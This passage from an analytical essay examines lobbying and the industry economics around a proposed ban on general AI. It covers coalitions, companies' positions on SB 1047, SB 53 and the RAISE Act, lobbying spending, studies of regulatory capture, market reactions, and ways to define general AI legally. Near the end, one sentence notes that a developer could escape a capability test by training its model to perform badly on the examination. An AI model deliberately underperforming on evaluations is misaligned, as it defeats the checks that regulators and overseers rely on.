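All three found that diversity can help, but Junk and Dwidar disagree about when. Junk argues that politicians worry more about the breadth of support when many groups are watching, and that competition makes unlike partners cooperate better. On issues that get little attention, the effort of holding such a coalition together may outweigh the benefits. Dwidar's result may differ because she studied agencies, whose officials have to read and answer technical comments even when few people are interested. The two also studied different countries, so the disagreement could have other causes.

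A vote to renew a ban on general AI would attract many lobbyists, and both Junk's and Lorenz's results suggest that a mixed coalition would have an advantage there. The definition of a permitted tool might get much less attention. If an American agency wrote it, Dwidar's result suggests that a charity and a tool firm would have an advantage if they commented together. In a European parliament, Junk's result suggests the firm might do better by allying only with other firms.

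The studies' findings also differ on money and coalition size. Lorenz found that large coalitions did worse than small ones, other things equal, and that campaign donations made no measurable difference. Dwidar found that larger and richer coalitions had more influence. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, which covers groups representing women, people of color, Native nations and the poor, found that diversity and money predicted influence, but working in a coalition did not by itself. Money may matter more at agencies because groups have to pay experts to write persuasive technical comments. Campaign donations are also only one way to spend money on lobbying.

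None of these studies proves that diversity caused the success. A charity may join a campaign because it already expects to win, and a bill with wide appeal will attract different kinds of supporters whether or not they lobby. Lorenz also counts a bill as a success when a committee takes it up, and many of those bills never become law.

The studies also don't isolate the effect of pairing a group that has a moral cause with one that stands to profit. Lorenz counts different industries as different interests, so a coalition of medical, legal and engineering software companies could look diverse without including any safety campaigners. Frontier labs could assemble a diverse coalition too, since hospitals, universities and patients' groups might all want general AI. When Republicans tried to repeal President Obama's health-care law in 2017, the opponents of repeal represented a much wider range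 of interests than the supporters, and the repeal failed. Lorenz suggests that this breadth may have given political cover to the senators who voted against repeal.

### Judging a warning by who delivers it

An experiment can separate the effect of a message from the effect of the group that delivers it. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) describes an experiment in which congressional staff in Washington each took part in a simulation of lobbying on health policy. The lobbying coalition was sometimes credible and sometimes not. The theory was that busy staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility instead of studying its claims.

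If staff do behave this way, a tool firm would gain a lot from having a respected charity deliver its warning about general AI. Staff might give a weak argument too much weight because it came from the charity, or ignore a true one because it came from the firm. Requiring the firm to disclose its funding of the charity would protect officials from the first mistake but make the second more likely.

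Researchers could directly test whether knowing who paid for a warning about general AI changes how much officials trust it. They would give officials the same warning but tell some that a charity had paid for it, some that a company selling AI tools had, and some that the company had funded the charity. The test should include both accurate and exaggerated warnings. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a drop in trust for good judgement even if officials had become equally suspicious of both.

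Even a well-designed experiment would measure only how people react in one sitting. A real official might meet the same lobbyist for years, come to rely on her for technical help and forget who employs her. Opponents would also have time to expose the funding or challenge the claims. The statistical studies cover years of real decisions, but they can't show which argument or relationship changed an official's mind.

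### When voters want the restriction

Comin and Hobijn assume that voters punish politicians who block a new technology, but many voters might reward politicians for blocking general AI. In the earlier example, a politician who faced elections needed a payment of at least 11. If supporting the ban made each later period in office worth 12 instead of 10, β would be 1.2 and the payment would fall to 1. With slightly more public support, the politician would keep the ban without any payment.

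If voters fear general AI, democracies might keep it banned for longer than autocracies do, the reverse of what Comin and Hobijn expect for ordinary technologies. Voters' fear alone could produce this pattern, so economists who found it could not conclude that tool firms had been unusually successful at lobbying or had lobbied unusually little.

The harm from delay would also be harder to judge for general AI. Every technology in Comin and Hobijn's data eventually came into use and none threatened a catastrophe, so they could reasonably treat slow adoption as a loss. The Italian estimate similarly counts lost output. A ban on general AI is meant to cause delay, and the harm from that delay has to be weighed against a disaster that nobody would observe if the ban worked.

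## What AI companies have lobbied for since 2023

AI companies have no ban to defend yet, but they have spent more than three years responding to proposals for ordinary safety rules. Some critics say the frontier labs play up the dangers of AI so that governments will adopt rules that smaller competitors can't afford. If so, the labs would ask for strict rules that they could easily meet themselves. Other critics say the labs praise regulation in general and then try to weaken each serious bill. In that case, they would prefer rules that were voluntary, narrow or a long way off.

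### OpenAI's call for licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate committee for a new agency that would license AI systems and could take a licence away. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing and compared it to a driving test. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called AI "too important not to regulate".

In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Bruce Yandle applied his own theory to Altman, describing him as a Baptist and a possible bootlegger, since OpenAI could help set the standards that every later company would have to meet. Yandle didn't claim to know whether Altman was sincere. He was also wary of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products alongside officials, because the companies could see what their competitors were developing.

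OpenAI partly addressed this in the same month, when it wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold of ability without licences or audits. This exemption would protect a small company that sold a modest chatbot, but a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would still need a licence as soon as its models were good enough to compete.

In Europe, OpenAI had asked for less regulation. In 2022 it told European Union officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, which would have spared the model the strictest duties in the draft AI Act. When these comments became public in June 2023, OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested them and that it supported the Act's goals. About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the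 remark. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that Google objected to some of the Act's rules on data, arguing that privacy-protecting technologies should take priority and that using them would make it hard to prove compliance or give officials direct access to datasets.

OpenAI's requests in Europe don't strictly contradict its call for licences, because a company can believe that GPT-3 was harmless and that a much stronger system would need a licence. But strict rules for future products cost a company much less to support than rules for products it already sells.

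### Positions on particular bills

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) mistakenly lists OpenAI among the supporters, but it is right that the bill split the industry. Elon Musk backed it, although his own company, xAI, would probably have had to comply.

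Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the bill. The company objected to penalties for poor safety practices that hadn't yet caused any harm. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the "nascency" of methods for evaluating AI was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". After the legislature made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, he told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

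A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained in 2025 that large fines for minor violations of the New York bill could hurt smaller companies, though one of the bill's sponsors said he had designed it not to apply to them. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after changes that brought it closer to California's law.

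OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted a national standard, but they disagreed about what should happen to state laws until Congress passed one. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration for federal law to override state laws on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a Republican plan to block state AI laws for ten years, which he considered too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The idea returned that autumn in a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill and a draft executive order. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* criticised both as part of an effort to minimise regulation. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025.

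| Company or person | Proposal | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US licensing agency, 2023 | Proposed it |
| OpenAI | EU AI Act | Said GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | SB 1047 | Opposed |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support |
| Elon Musk | SB 1047 | Supported |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead |
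| OpenAI, Anthropic | RAISE Act | Supported the final version |
| OpenAI, Google | Federal pre-emption | Asked for it |
| Anthropic | Ten-year block on state laws | Opposed |

### What the companies spend

Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic still spend less than the older technology companies, but they are catching up. The figures below come from the Norwegian news site Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

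| Company | Federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. It also spent more than any other big technology company in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

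OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026. Nvidia seems to account for much of the recent spending. The three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent $3.17 million of that, according to Quartz (2026), which leaves about $2.9 million for Nvidia.

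These totals are a poor guide to what the companies want. They include lobbying on taxes, competition law and other matters unrelated to AI safety. In the United States, companies must also disclose which topics and bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took, so a company trying to strengthen a safety standard could file the same form as one trying to block it. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's topics in the second quarter included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

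AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that has backed candidates who favour oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

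### Research on capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They were asked which outcomes would count as regulatory capture and how companies were trying to achieve them.

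| How companies influence policy | Interviews that called it important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing regulation as a threat to innovation | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Using the status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

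Most of the experts feared that industry would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One said AI developers had little to protect because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, which is no longer true. The other said regulation added little to the barrier that billion-dollar training runs already created. This still holds for companies that want to build a frontier model, but not for a small company that adapts somebody else's.

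Wei and colleagues add, citing news reports, that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. By one count they cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Yet most of the experts they interviewed did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and the interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047.

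In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They first listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, hiring former officials, playing down risks and ignoring existing laws. They took 25 articles from a collection shared among researchers and 75 from Reuters' coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people read each article and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 249 instances. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter approach.

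The researchers did not try to measure how much capture there is, and their total would be a bad estimate of it. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the shared articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, so the choice of articles greatly affected the results. Before their discussions, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. A company breaking copyright law could also count as an instance, though that is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. None of the 27 mechanisms is asking for a strict rule to burden competitors, so the study can't show whether labs do this more or less often than they ask for weaker rules.

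*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) covers 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited. In comments of the same length, businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. It doesn't rule out influence in private meetings, such as those in which broadcasters lobbied the FCC in the 1970s.

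Yew and Judge make a conceptual argument, drawing on the legal scholar Tim Wu, that companies can use safety technology to shape the law. If companies present methods for evaluating AI as scientific but immature, officials may rely on voluntary standards that the companies control. Yew and Judge accept that the methods may still work. Tool firms could also defend a ban by arguing that the methods are immature. Amodei thought in 2024 that evaluation methods were too immature for detailed legislation, and a tool firm could later say they were too immature to justify lifting the ban.

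Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) explains why AI regulation may be especially easy for companies to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) summarises his reasons as the technology's fast pace of change, companies' greater knowledge of it than regulators have, and the concentration of resources in a few companies. This is a prediction based on the nature of the industry, and a ban might change some of those conditions. For example, if tools improved more slowly than general AI does now, officials would have more time to learn about them.

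### Keeping out competitors or weakening the rules

The record better supports the accusation that labs want weaker rules than the accusation that they want to exclude competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the state bills, and even Anthropic asked California to soften it before supporting it. OpenAI and Google then asked for a federal override of state laws. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, describes a wider campaign to portray regulation as opposed to innovation. Companies that wanted to use regulation against their rivals would have had less reason to resist so much of it.

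But the desire for weaker rules doesn't explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53 or opposed the block on state laws. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some lawmakers think the company is using safety to take control of the market. The former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

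Whether that is true depends on who has to comply. A safety law that cost every company $5 million a year would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million a year. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the same cost would be less than 1% of their revenue. When David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture in October 2025, Amodei pointed to this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

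His reply is convincing about start-ups, but SB 53 could still give Anthropic an advantage over another large developer that had spent less on safety. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more. Anthropic had published a safety plan two years before SB 53 required one. A sincere company would do the same, though, and SB 53 cost Anthropic so little that its support for the law is weak evidence of its motives.

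Export controls are a better example of safety and commercial interests coinciding. Anthropic has cited national security in arguing for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. The limits also make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with Anthropic. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued that the limits damage American leadership in technology. Each company's view of national security suits its business, but that doesn't show which company is right.

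### The proposed ban on superintelligence

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by September 2026 technology executives were asking for regulation more urgently, but President Trump and Congress were not rushing to respond. Amodei stated his view in the title of an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives were also urging the United Nations to act when Sanders introduced his bill.

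An executive who thinks AI is dangerous has good reason to prefer an international rule, because if one lab slows down alone, its competitors can overtake it and the danger remains. DuPont similarly wanted limits on CFCs to apply worldwide. But an executive who wanted no rules at all could also call for an international agreement, because governments might take years to negotiate one. It would be more informative to know whether the company's lobbyists are asking Congress to pass a particular bill, and whether that bill would restrict something the company already sells.

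A call for regulation also doesn't imply support for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A lab could accept safety tests, incident reports and even licences, but still fight a permanent ban on the systems it hopes to build. Supporters of the ban could then quote its executives' warnings about catastrophe against it.

The spending totals and the research on capture don't show whether any narrow-tool firm or trade association has backed or opposed a ban on general AI. Most of this evidence concerns frontier labs, the largest technology companies and Nvidia. A company that makes only X-ray software might not lobby on AI policy while no ban is close to passing.

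Such a company might also struggle to lobby through an existing trade association. Some experts told Wei and colleagues that large companies may have more control over these associations' decisions, and a congressional staff member said that the associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A tool firm that belonged to the same association as Google would probably have to campaign for a ban on its own or help found a new group. If tool firms founded one soon after a ban passed, that would be an early sign that they were organising to defend it.

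## Which AI firms would gain from a ban and which would lose

Even where a company has said nothing about a ban on general AI, its finances are a rough guide to what it would want. A company's yearly gain from a ban is approximately:

gain = tool profit under the ban − tool profit without the ban − q × G

G is the yearly profit a company would make if it succeeded in selling general AI, and q is its chance of succeeding. A company with a 20% chance of making $50 billion a year can expect $10 billion a year on average. The table applies the formula to three invented companies, in billions of dollars a year.

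| Company | Tool profit under the ban | Tool profit without it | q | Gain if G is 50 | Gain if G is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-tool firm | 3 | 1 | 2% | +1 | −8 |
| Leading lab | 10 | 6 | 20% | −6 | −96 |
| Trailing lab | 10 | 6 | 5% | +1.5 | −21 |

The narrow-tool firm's 2% is the small chance that it will start a general-AI programme or buy into one later.

The two labs earn the same from tools and differ only in their chance of success. If G is 50, such a lab loses from a ban when its chance is above 8% and gains when it is below. A leading lab that fell far enough behind would therefore have a financial reason to start supporting a ban, much as DuPont had with CFCs, even though general AI would be no more dangerous than before.

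The answer also depends heavily on the size of G. Aguirre writes that companies hope to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion in yearly output. $50 billion is only 0.05% of that output. If G is $500 billion, all three companies lose from a ban, and the narrow-tool firm would gain only if its chance of success were below 0.4%. Competition among several successful labs could make G much smaller. Two executives looking at the same company finances could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a ban would help their company.

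The formula counts only money. An executive who expected general AI to cause a catastrophe might support a ban whatever it cost the company.

### Frontier labs

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At the end of that day it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). To give investors a 10% return on that value, Anthropic would eventually have to make about $175 billion a year.

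Some of that could come from AI tools. Businesses accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's sales in early 2026, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026), and many of them would presumably keep paying for software that helps their lawyers and programmers. We can't tell from the share price how much investors are paying for these products and how much for the hope of general AI. But anyone who bought shares partly for that hope has a reason to oppose a ban, because they have already paid for profits that a ban might prevent.

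A ban could also reduce the labs' existing sales. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models. Requests in which a model used outside software accounted for almost none of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in 2024, but about half by April 2026. Many of these requests might stay legal under a ban, because a person may direct each step. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI use and probably has more programmers among its customers than other services do.

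Investors don't seem to mind a short delay. Anthropic's shares jumped when it said on 30 November that it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But the rise doesn't suggest that shareholders would welcome a ban, because Anthropic can sell its current agents during the delay and the next model afterwards, and in the same announcement Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

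### Chip makers and cloud companies

In September 2026, the heads of three AI companies called for slower development of frontier models. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% the next Monday, while shares of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Tiarsmith (2026) describes billions of dollars in market value moving from chips to software in *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*.

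Alphabet's rise is surprising because it owns Google DeepMind. Roytburg explains it by distinguishing companies that need AI spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it. Suppose two companies each spend $40 billion a year on data centres, mainly because the other does. If both cut to $20 billion, each saves $20 billion and neither falls behind, but their suppliers lose $40 billion in sales.

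This is the closest thing to a market test of a ban, but it is a rough one, because it covers one day of trading and a slowdown would leave general agents on sale. A ban could leave cloud companies with data centres built for products they could no longer offer. Many of them borrowed to build, and they would still owe that money. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, reports in *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026) that the biggest spenders, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, together issued more than $100 billion in bonds in 2025.

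Nvidia would keep many customers under a ban. Aguirre expects tool AI to be "an enormous industry" that still needs huge amounts of specialised hardware (*Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*). Nvidia could be very profitable under a ban and still lose from it if it would have sold even more chips without one. Its interests may also differ from those of the labs it supplies. Deutscher (2026) reports that shares in AI infrastructure fell on 25 November while Anthropic's rose (*AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*).

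### Legal and business-software companies

On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. One reviewed contracts, sorted confidentiality agreements and tracked whether a company was following regulations. Early the next week, investors sold shares in companies with similar products. Marchese's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* reports that the plug-in threatened Thomson Reuters' core business. Kahn's *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (2026), which refers to software as a service, or software rented by subscription, reports that technology companies lost $285 billion in value within 24 hours.

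| Company | Main business | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | Nearly 20% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal research and software | About 15% |
| RELX | Legal and scientific databases | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Professional information | 13% |
| DocuSign, Salesforce, Adobe | Business software | 7–11% |
| London Stock Exchange Group | Financial data and exchanges | 8.5% |
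| Sage | Accounting software | 5.5% |
| Pearson | Education | About 4% |

The figures for the London Stock Exchange Group, Sage and Pearson come from Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders*, and the others from Goodman. The Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell only 1.6%. Shares in companies that sell legal products mostly fell furthest, which is consistent with investors fearing competition from the new plug-in. Financial-service shares fell a few days later, when Anthropic released a model aimed at financial work. OpenAI added to the pressure that week with a coding assistant that could also write documents and presentations, according to Fortune (2026).

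Investors had started to worry before the plug-ins appeared. BIS found that software shares fell by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026. The research firm Prometeia studied how large American companies' shares reacted to news about generative AI. For events from 2022 to 2025, software and IT shares did 0.37% better than expected over the following ten days. When events up to February 2026 were included, they did 0.75% worse, according to FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*.

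Lenders could gain from a ban too. Private credit funds, which lend to companies directly instead of buying their bonds, had more than $500 billion in loans to SaaS companies at the end of 2025, according to the BIS. If general agents took those companies' customers, some of the loans might go unpaid. But in *AI disruption in private credit*, Avalos, Cornelli and Eren (2026) found that less than 1% of the software loans held by one group of these lenders were behind on payments. The lenders also hadn't started charging software companies higher interest than other borrowers, so they may not yet think a ban is worth lobbying for.

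### What a fall in share prices can show

Suppose a legal-software company worth $40 billion loses 15% of its value, or $6 billion, when a general agent goes on sale. If investors are right about the damage, and a permanent ban would undo all of it, the ban is worth $6 billion to the company's shareholders.

A real ban would probably be worth less. If half the damage comes from AI tools that would stay legal, the ban saves the company $3 billion in value, which is about $300 million a year for investors who want a 10% return. If they expect the ban to last only five years, it is worth about $1.1 billion today.

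The February falls are especially hard to interpret because the product that triggered them might still be legal under a ban. A plug-in that reviews a contract and leaves the decisions to a lawyer is close to tool AI. If Anthropic could keep selling it, Thomson Reuters would still have a new competitor.

A ban might also do little to protect software companies from new competitors, because programmers could still use coding assistants under a tool-only regime. Avalos and colleagues explain that AI can hurt a software company by replacing its product, but also by making software cheaper to develop, which draws in competitors and shrinks profit margins. Kahn compares this with desktop publishing, which some people expected to destroy commercial printing. Instead, the number of American print shops rose to a record 62,000 in 1995, and the extra competition then cut into their profits and forced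 many to merge.

Share prices can also understate the value of a ban, because they fall only when investors learn something new. Avalos and colleagues found that software companies' valuation premium over other technology companies had been shrinking since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By February 2026, investors had already priced in much of the threat from AI.

The causes of later share price movements are even less certain. Salesforce and ServiceNow, which both sell business software, rose sharply in August after good results (Sirois, 2026, *AI Isn't Eating SaaS*). ServiceNow then fell 19% in October because its contracts were growing more slowly, according to *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (Moadel, 2026). By 22 November it had lost almost 43% since January, according to *Salesforce Aktie* (2026), published by the German investment site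 AktienCheck.

Salesforce's shares fell 9.45% on one day in November amid worries about AI, but also reports of layoffs and a cyberattack (Silverman, *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*). They fell again in December after a weak forecast, despite an excellent quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, cautions that share prices can't show whether customers are replacing paid software with programs they build themselves.

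Comparing many companies over many events reduces this problem. Borri and colleagues measured how closely each company's share price followed growth in AI use. In the five days around a new frontier model, the shares that followed it most closely did 1.7% better than those that followed it least. Adjusting for other common influences on share prices reduced the difference to 0.9% and made it less statistically certain. New frontier models therefore seem to help some companies relative to others, and the companies they help least are the most likely to gain from a ban.

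Health was among the lowest-ranked industries. Most health companies sell something other than medical AI tools, so the ranking doesn't show that makers of those tools would gain from a ban. A much smaller study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), examined 31 companies around three events in early 2026. Their share price reactions varied, and the largest falls in February were among companies whose revenue AI threatened most directly.

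The best test would be how tool firms' shares respond to news about a ban itself, but the response would be tiny while a ban was unlikely. If a ban would raise a company's value by 10%, and a committee vote raised the chance of a ban from 1% to 2%, the shares should rise by about 0.1%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes.

### Tool firms that depend on the labs

Thomson Reuters competes with the frontier labs and also buys from them. Its legal assistant, CoCounsel, runs on several language models, including custom ones from OpenAI, according to Canadian Lawyer. A ban that stopped OpenAI from improving its models could also stop CoCounsel from improving. If the ban made OpenAI withdraw a model, Thomson Reuters would have to find another supplier or build its own.

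Suppose the narrow-tool firm in the first example depends on a lab in this way, and the ban slows its tools' improvement so much that they earn a profit of $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion. Its gain becomes 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 billion dollars, so it should oppose the ban. A company that had trained its own model on its own collection of X-rays would be safer. Some of the best scientific tools already belong to a frontier lab. Google owns AlphaFold, but it would care much less about AlphaFold's earnings under a ban than about what happened to its general models.

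The labs might also become stronger competitors. Aguirre expects companies that can't build ever-larger models to put their resources into making smaller systems better and more specialised. He thinks this would leave plenty of room for start-ups, and customers would probably benefit. But an established maker of X-ray software might then have to compete with hundreds of Google's engineers.

Many business-software companies also plan to sell agents themselves. ServiceNow raised its AI target in the same week that its shares fell 19%, and Salesforce increasingly relies on its own AI products. Such companies should oppose a ban if their agents would earn them more than the ban would add to their tool profits, even if other companies' agents were taking some of their customers. But if their own agents always worked under human direction, those agents might stay legal, and the companies could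 then gain from the ban.

General agents might even increase demand for existing software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that agents will use these programs instead of replacing them. He has a commercial interest in optimism about AI, but the software companies' behaviour gives his view some support. On 24 February Anthropic announced that Cowork could connect to products from Docusign, Intuit, Salesforce and others, and software shares rose. James Cortada, a historian of information technology, told Kahn that customers would probably use AI features from their existing suppliers, because replacing something as important as a payroll system is too risky.

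Oliver Hart, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on contracts, is less sure. He told Kahn that AI makes it cheaper for software companies to adapt a product to each customer, which should help them keep business. But customers who feel trapped by the fees a supplier charges to move their data might build their own software, or threaten to do so to get a lower price. Companies with satisfied customers would then have less to gain from a ban than companies whose customers stay only because leaving is expensive.

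### Would agents beat tools without a ban?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI limited to helping people will lose to AI that acts on its own. One reason is that people take time to check the AI's work. If a lawyer spends an hour on a contract, half of it checking the program's work, even an instant program can only cut the hour to 30 minutes, a limit that doesn't apply to an agent that needs no checking. People can also make the results worse. In chess tournaments where players used computers, human judgement at first improved on the computer's moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

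Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run its own experiments and spend longer on harder problems. It can also do a tool's job by answering without acting, so it should never do worse than a tool if it has learned when not to act.

If he is right, narrow-tool firms need a ban more as agents improve. In the first example, the firm's tool profit without a ban would fall from $1 billion to nothing, and its gain from a ban would double to $2 billion. Its customers would also lose more from the ban, because they would be going without a better product.

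Borri and colleagues measured rapid growth in agent use, which fits Branwen's prediction, but people may be using agents for new work without giving up their tools. Much of a current agent's ability also comes from training on fixed collections of text, so a tool built on the same model can be nearly as intelligent. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the spread of agents. A hospital might keep a radiologist in charge for years after an agent could do the job faster, because it wants a person to be responsible for mistakes. The makers of its X-ray tools would then have less need for a ban.

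Tool firms would still face the same pressure under a ban. A company that let its program approve routine contracts without a lawyer could offer faster service than its competitors. Tool firms might therefore want a strict ban on general AI but loose limits on the autonomy of their own products.

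## How the legal definition of general AI could favour some firms

A company can't tell whether it would gain from a ban on general AI until it knows which products the law will count as general AI. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year from a legal-research tool and is losing customers to a frontier lab's agent. A definition that covers only the agent might raise the company's profit to $70 million, while one that also covers the tool would end its business. The company would then earn $20 million a year more under the narrower definition than with no ban, and $70 million a year more than under the broader definition.

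A company could stay out of the public argument over a ban and still send lawyers to a consultation on how to count a model's training operations. The dairy industry had a similar interest in which margarine counted as artificially coloured.

### Four ways to draw the line

A law could compare an AI system's abilities with a person's. Such a test would be close to what campaigners fear, but someone has to choose the tasks and the people. Suppose examiners set 1,000 mental tasks, and a model beats the average adult on 800 of them and a specialist on 300. The model would count as better than people at most tasks only if the law used the average adult for comparison. Aguirre's table of AI types, in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, puts models such as Claude 3.5 at about the average human level and has a separate category for AI that does most tasks as well as experts.

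Frontier labs would want the law to compare AI with specialists, and tool firms would want it to compare AI with average adults. The labs would also want the definition to cover only AI that outperforms people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by supporters of a ban, defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Read literally, that would exempt a model that failed at one of them. A developer could also avoid the definition by training its model to do badly in the examination, or by selling it as a dozen specialised products. Examiners could respond by testing the underlying model, but a simple tool for legal work would then count as general AI along with the chat assistant built on the same model.

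Labs could also point to their models' failures. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the software blogger Ganglani (2026) wrote in October that nothing on the market met the Sanders bill's definition of superintelligence, because the best models still failed at work a competent intern could do. A lab could make the same argument to examiners while telling investors how much skilled work its models can do.

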